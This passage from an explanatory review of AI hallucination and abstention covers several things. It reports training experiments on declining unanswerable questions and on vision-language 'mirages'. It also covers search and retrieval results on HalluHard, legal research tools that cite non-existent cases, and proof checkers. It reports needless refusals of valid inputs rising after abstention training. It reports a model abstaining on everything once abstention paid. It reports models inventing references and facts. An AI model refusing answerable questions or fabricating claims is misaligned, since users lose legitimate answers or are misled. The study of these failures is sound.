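Results from the 7-billion-parameter model, which learned from example answers, are better evidence that abstention can carry over. On SQuAD, the model declined 69% of the unanswerable questions instead of 13%, and about three-quarters of its refusals were justified. But SQuAD has the same format as the training data, a passage followed by a question. On MMLU, which has a different format, the model still declined only about 17% of the questions it should have declined.

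The two reinforcement-learning results may differ because the studies rewarded abstention under different conditions. Arora and colleagues rewarded it on any problem, even a solvable one. Zhou and colleagues rewarded it only when the question had no answer, which was true of about 12% of the easier training questions. A right answer earned up to twice as much as a correct abstention. Their model therefore gained nothing by abstaining on a question that was answerable but too hard for it. When they raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, the model abstained on everything. The models also differed in size, so the rewards may not fully explain the different results.

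Other evidence is just as mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning also abstained more on subjects outside its training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from example answers extends poorly to new domains, and that later fine-tuning can weaken it.

### New subjects and new faults

"New kind of input" can mean a new subject or a new reason for declining, and an experiment on image models separates the two. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) try to prevent mirages, which are confident descriptions of images the model never received. They argue that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image when the question gives away the answer, and never includes an example with the image missing.

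The method first trains the component that connects images to language, so that it matches each question with the right image. It then presents each training question four times: with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model must answer in the first case and decline in the others. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the share of faulty inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

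Learning to decline faulty inputs carried over very well to new fields. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times, each time leaving out one of ten fields, which ranged from chest X-rays to scanned documents. The model produced mirages on 9.0% of the faulty inputs from the omitted field, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten.

Learned abstention carried over to new faults much less reliably. In the next table, every version after the first was also trained on valid images with normal answers. The figures are mirage rates for each kind of faulty input and needless refusal rates for valid images, all in percent.

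| Faulty images in training | Blank | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no added training | 72 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| None | 100 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Blank only | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Wrong, same field | 62 | 25 | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong, other field | 68 | 48 | 8 | 3 |
| Both kinds of wrong image | 22 | 15 | 2 | 26 |
| All three | 0 | 17 | 1 | 22 |

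Ahmed and colleagues found that a model trained to decline blank images still described wrong ones 92% of the time. This was far worse than the original model, because training on valid images alone strengthens the tendency to answer. Training on wrong images from the same field helped the model decline those from other fields, presumably because they are easier to recognize as wrong. They also tried training on unanswerable questions about valid images, with the same wording for the refusal, but the mirage rate on faulty images was still 77%.

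This is the clearest support here for the pattern view, although the pattern is broader than a list of memorised questions. The model learned to decline when the image was blank, even in fields it had not trained on, but not whenever an image fails to support an answer.

Even with the full method, mirages remained common when the image was plausible but wrong. Averaged over four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. Wrong images may be more dangerous in a hospital, since a doctor will notice a blank scan more easily than another patient's X-ray. The automatic judge overcounted mirages compared with human annotators, so the true rates are probably lower.

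The method also made the models refuse valid images more often. Needless refusals in the same four runs rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. One run on another model refused 44% of valid images, and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%. Making the first word of a refusal less probable afterwards reduced needless refusals but increased mirages.

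The table suggests that adding known faults to the training data works, but a developer can only add faults that somebody has thought of. The same limit probably applies to text, where a model that has learned to decline questions about birthdays it doesn't know may still write instructions for "dotenv-vault-lite".

### Training on errors and on reasons

Training a model to recognise errors might give it a more general ability than training it to produce particular refusals. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, gave models summaries with planted errors, such as "October" where the document has "November". The models learned to label each token as faithful or corrupted, but did not practise writing summaries. The researchers then removed the labelling component, kept the other changes to the network, and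 had the models write.

On 11 summarisation datasets not used in training, this method had the highest factual consistency score averaged across three base models, though it wasn't best on every model. Training only on correct tokens worked noticeably worse, which fits the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues that a hallucination detector needs examples of falsehoods. But Qwen3-8B improved even when its labels were random, so learning to spot errors can't explain all of its gain. The method also did well in translation, but after separate training on translations. The study therefore shows transfer to new documents but not between tasks, and it doesn't test abstention.

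Anthropic's work on training behaviours other than abstention suggests that the content of the training matters more than its similarity to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising somebody is very different from facing the dilemma. Training directly on cases like the test cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) is less optimistic overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

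Neither source is about abstention, and good principles can't give a model the ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, which it needs in order to decline a question. But most of the studies above trained models on individual cases, each with a reward or an example answer. A comparable experiment on abstention would train a model on the reasons for admitting ignorance, then test it on questions about missing attachments and invented software packages. The test would also include questions about attachments and packages that do exist, to catch needless refusals.

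## Whether search, tools and checkers remove the failure

Training a model to abstain helps mainly with the faults that its developers thought to include in the training. Another approach keeps the model the same but changes the system around it, by letting the model look things up or running its answers through a checker. Kalai and Vempala's statistical limit concerns what a model writes from memory, so a system might avoid the limit even if the model on its own never does. The limit on computation also applies to systems, but Imamura's version only requires a reliable system to leave some questions unanswered.

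### From recalling a fact to reading it

The usual form of retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for passages relevant to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model can then read an obscure birthday in a passage, so it no longer matters how often the date appeared in the training data. The reversal curse matters less too, because models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

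Search works very well for short questions that a web page answers directly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 without search got only about half of the questions right. Search also helps with longer texts on well-documented subjects. On FActScore, which checks biographies claim by claim, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing and 3.7% without it.

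Four things can still go wrong:

- The model doesn't search. In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, Churchill (2026) describes how an AI news filter at a small firm picked out a real Anthropic announcement about laboratory equipment, which the firm's triage then dismissed as a probable invention. Fetching one page showed that it was real.
- The search finds a wrong source. An old page that still has Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain would lead a model to repeat the outdated claim, now with a citation.
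- The model misreads a right source, for example by taking a crossed-out old price for the current one.
- The model adds detail that the source doesn't contain. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cites the real paper on SimpleQA, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

A model that tends strongly to guess from memory will not necessarily invent information that is missing from a document it is given. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 usually guesses when it lacks the answer. But when Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models for a figure that did not appear in a long document, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%.

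The other test, *Calling the AI bluff*, comes from Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI agents. It had 16 models extract details from web pages that lacked some of them but contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" on a page with no current price. The models filled in 20.2% of the missing details when the prompt told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess, and 70.7% without that instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol filled in 6 of 36 with the instruction and 30 of 36 without it. Some of the increase may come from models assuming they had to put something in every field. The test was run only once. It scored only pages where the detail was missing, so it doesn't show whether the instruction also made models overlook details that were there.

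### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard is a harder test because it requires long answers with sources. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

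To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini searches for each cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In programming, where answers seldom cite anything, the judge flags a whole answer if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

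The researchers ran two leading models both ways. The figures are hallucination rates in percent:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
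| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

In *HalluHard*, search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, from 60% to about 30%, and cut GPT-5.2's by about 29%. The benchmark's website also lists GPT-5.2 at about 30% with search, but the table in the paper gives 38.2%.

Search did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming. Their hallucination rates rose slightly with search, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate in law ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how much the model reasoned, a bigger difference than search made.

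Opus gained more from search than GPT-5.2 did, and Google's FACTS benchmark suggests a similar pattern for Opus and the older GPT-5. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 from memory and 73.2 with search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7. The two parts of the benchmark use different questions, so the gaps don't measure the effect of search alone.

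Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share with content the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. With search on, a bad reference was the only fault in at most about 1% of claims, so a reader who only checked that the references existed would miss most of the remaining problems.

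Part of this is a limitation of the tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could. A better browsing tool should remove some of these errors without changing the model. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between them.

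Fan and colleagues' rates measure how often the cited source fails to support a claim, and a claim can be true even if its source doesn't mention it. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The models date from late 2025, and current models probably have lower rates, since GPT-5.2 already had a much lower rate than GPT-5 (58.8% against 71.8%, both without extended reasoning or search).

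Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate tended to rise from turn to turn in the fields with citations, but it fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained more often on invented artworks and paper titles than on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which makes a model more likely to guess. If a model searches only when it detects that it lacks an answer, it will be most likely to skip the search on these obscure items.

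### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of retrieval as a commercial product. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, legal research companies promised "hallucination-free" citations because their products used RAG, but they gave no hard evidence and did not precisely define hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

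The tools still did better than GPT-4. In a summary reprinted by infoDOCKET (2024), the researchers called the difference "a substantial improvement" and noted that the tools could sometimes spot a mistaken premise in a question. LexisNexis disputed the results, and its chief product officer told Law360 that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*).

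The Stanford study is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study, and about a third of the claims from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 still failed its checks with search on. But these are general-purpose models, and HalluHard counts individual claims, while the Stanford study counted queries. HalluHard's result shows that such questions remain difficult, but not whether the commercial tools have improved.

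Court filings provide even less information about error rates. The tracker of American cases that Voss cites shows that people submit unchecked AI output to courts, but its count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. In one case, a court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed the invented ones. Even a simple check is useful only if somebody runs it, which is a good reason to build it into the system.

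### What a proof checker can guarantee

A search system still depends on a language model to read the sources. A proof checker such as Lean avoids that weakness because it checks proofs without a language model. A person or a model writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the earlier steps. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof.

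Distribution shift doesn't affect proof checking, because the checker doesn't compare a proof with earlier ones. If a model wrote a thousand faulty proofs and one valid one, only the valid one would pass, provided the checker has no bugs and the proofs rely on no extra axioms. This makes proof checkers especially useful for new problems, such as those AI systems solved in late 2026.

The checker also can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. For example, the claim that subtracting 5 from a whole number never gives a negative result is false, since 3 − 5 = −2. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean will accept a proof that n − 5 is never negative for any natural number n. A theorem can also be worthless because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

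Someone therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes expertise, and a model that writes both the statement and the proof can write a wrong statement that looks natural.

Imamura's result implies that a system stating only theorems with checked proofs must sometimes stop without an answer. Failing to find a proof of a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

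Few everyday questions have a check this strong, although many have a weaker one:

| Question | Available check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Do these moves solve the puzzle? | A program that carries them out | If they fail, whether any solution exists |
| Does this program work? | Running tests | Its behaviour on inputs that the tests leave out |
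| Does this software package exist? | The official package registry | Whether the package is safe and does what the model claims |
| Did the user attach a file? | One line of ordinary code | Whether it is the right file |
| Does this source support this claim? | A careful reader, human or machine | Whether the reader, or the source, is mistaken |
| Will this treatment suit this patient? | None in advance | Nearly everything |

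A package registry is a better check than a web search because it is a complete list of what can be installed from it. If "dotenv-vault-lite" isn't in the JavaScript registry, a system that looks up every package name before showing the code would catch the error. The web has no complete list of scientific discoveries, news events or people's birthdays. A search may find nothing because the thing doesn't exist, is too recent or isn't on any website, or because the query was poor.

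### Whether a reliable system counts as a fix

Users deal with the whole system, so a falsehood that a checker removes before they see it does them no harm. Engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and Meyerson and colleagues did the same with language models when their system made over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. On this view, it matters little whether the model alone can avoid hallucination.

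At least one court has also focused on the whole product. According to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. The court regarded the summaries as Google's "own statement", so the company could not rely on the protections that search engines have for displaying other people's pages.

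One argument against counting this as a fix is that checking takes time and money. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers, or about five minutes per claim, because they first had to understand the papers. The automatic judge is far cheaper, at about one cent per answer for web searches plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini. That may be acceptable for a legal brief, but it adds up quickly for a free chatbot, and checking also makes every answer slower.

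Cheap checking also lets errors through. Suppose 30% of a model's claims lack support, and a checker classifies 88% of both supported and unsupported claims correctly, roughly the agreement rate of the HalluHard judge. Of 100 claims, 26.4 of the 30 unsupported ones get caught and 3.6 get through. The checker also rejects 8.4 of the 70 good claims. Among the claims that pass, the unsupported share is

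3.6 / (3.6 + 61.6) ≈ 5.5%

This is a large improvement on 30%. But if the remaining errors are independent, an answer with twelve claims that all passed the check has only about an even chance of being fully supported. The result would be worse if the checker and the model tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely when both are language models. A second check by a similar model would then help less than it would if its errors were independent.

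Developers use the same model in many different products, and each product needs its own search, checks and instructions. The extraction test shows how much can depend on a single line in the prompt. When the search fails or a developer leaves it out, the model still tends to guess.

Whether the system counts as a fix depends on the question. Where a complete registry or a proof checker exists and the system always uses it, the remedy works even on unfamiliar inputs, and it seems reasonable to call the problem fixed even though the network inside is fallible. Search is a partial fix, since the model still has to decide when to search and then read what it finds.

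Some questions have no answer in any source, such as what a dead politician privately intended if no evidence survives, or what the economy will do next year. Search can find relevant evidence and opinions, but the model still has to recognise that they don't settle the question and present its answer as a judgement or a guess.
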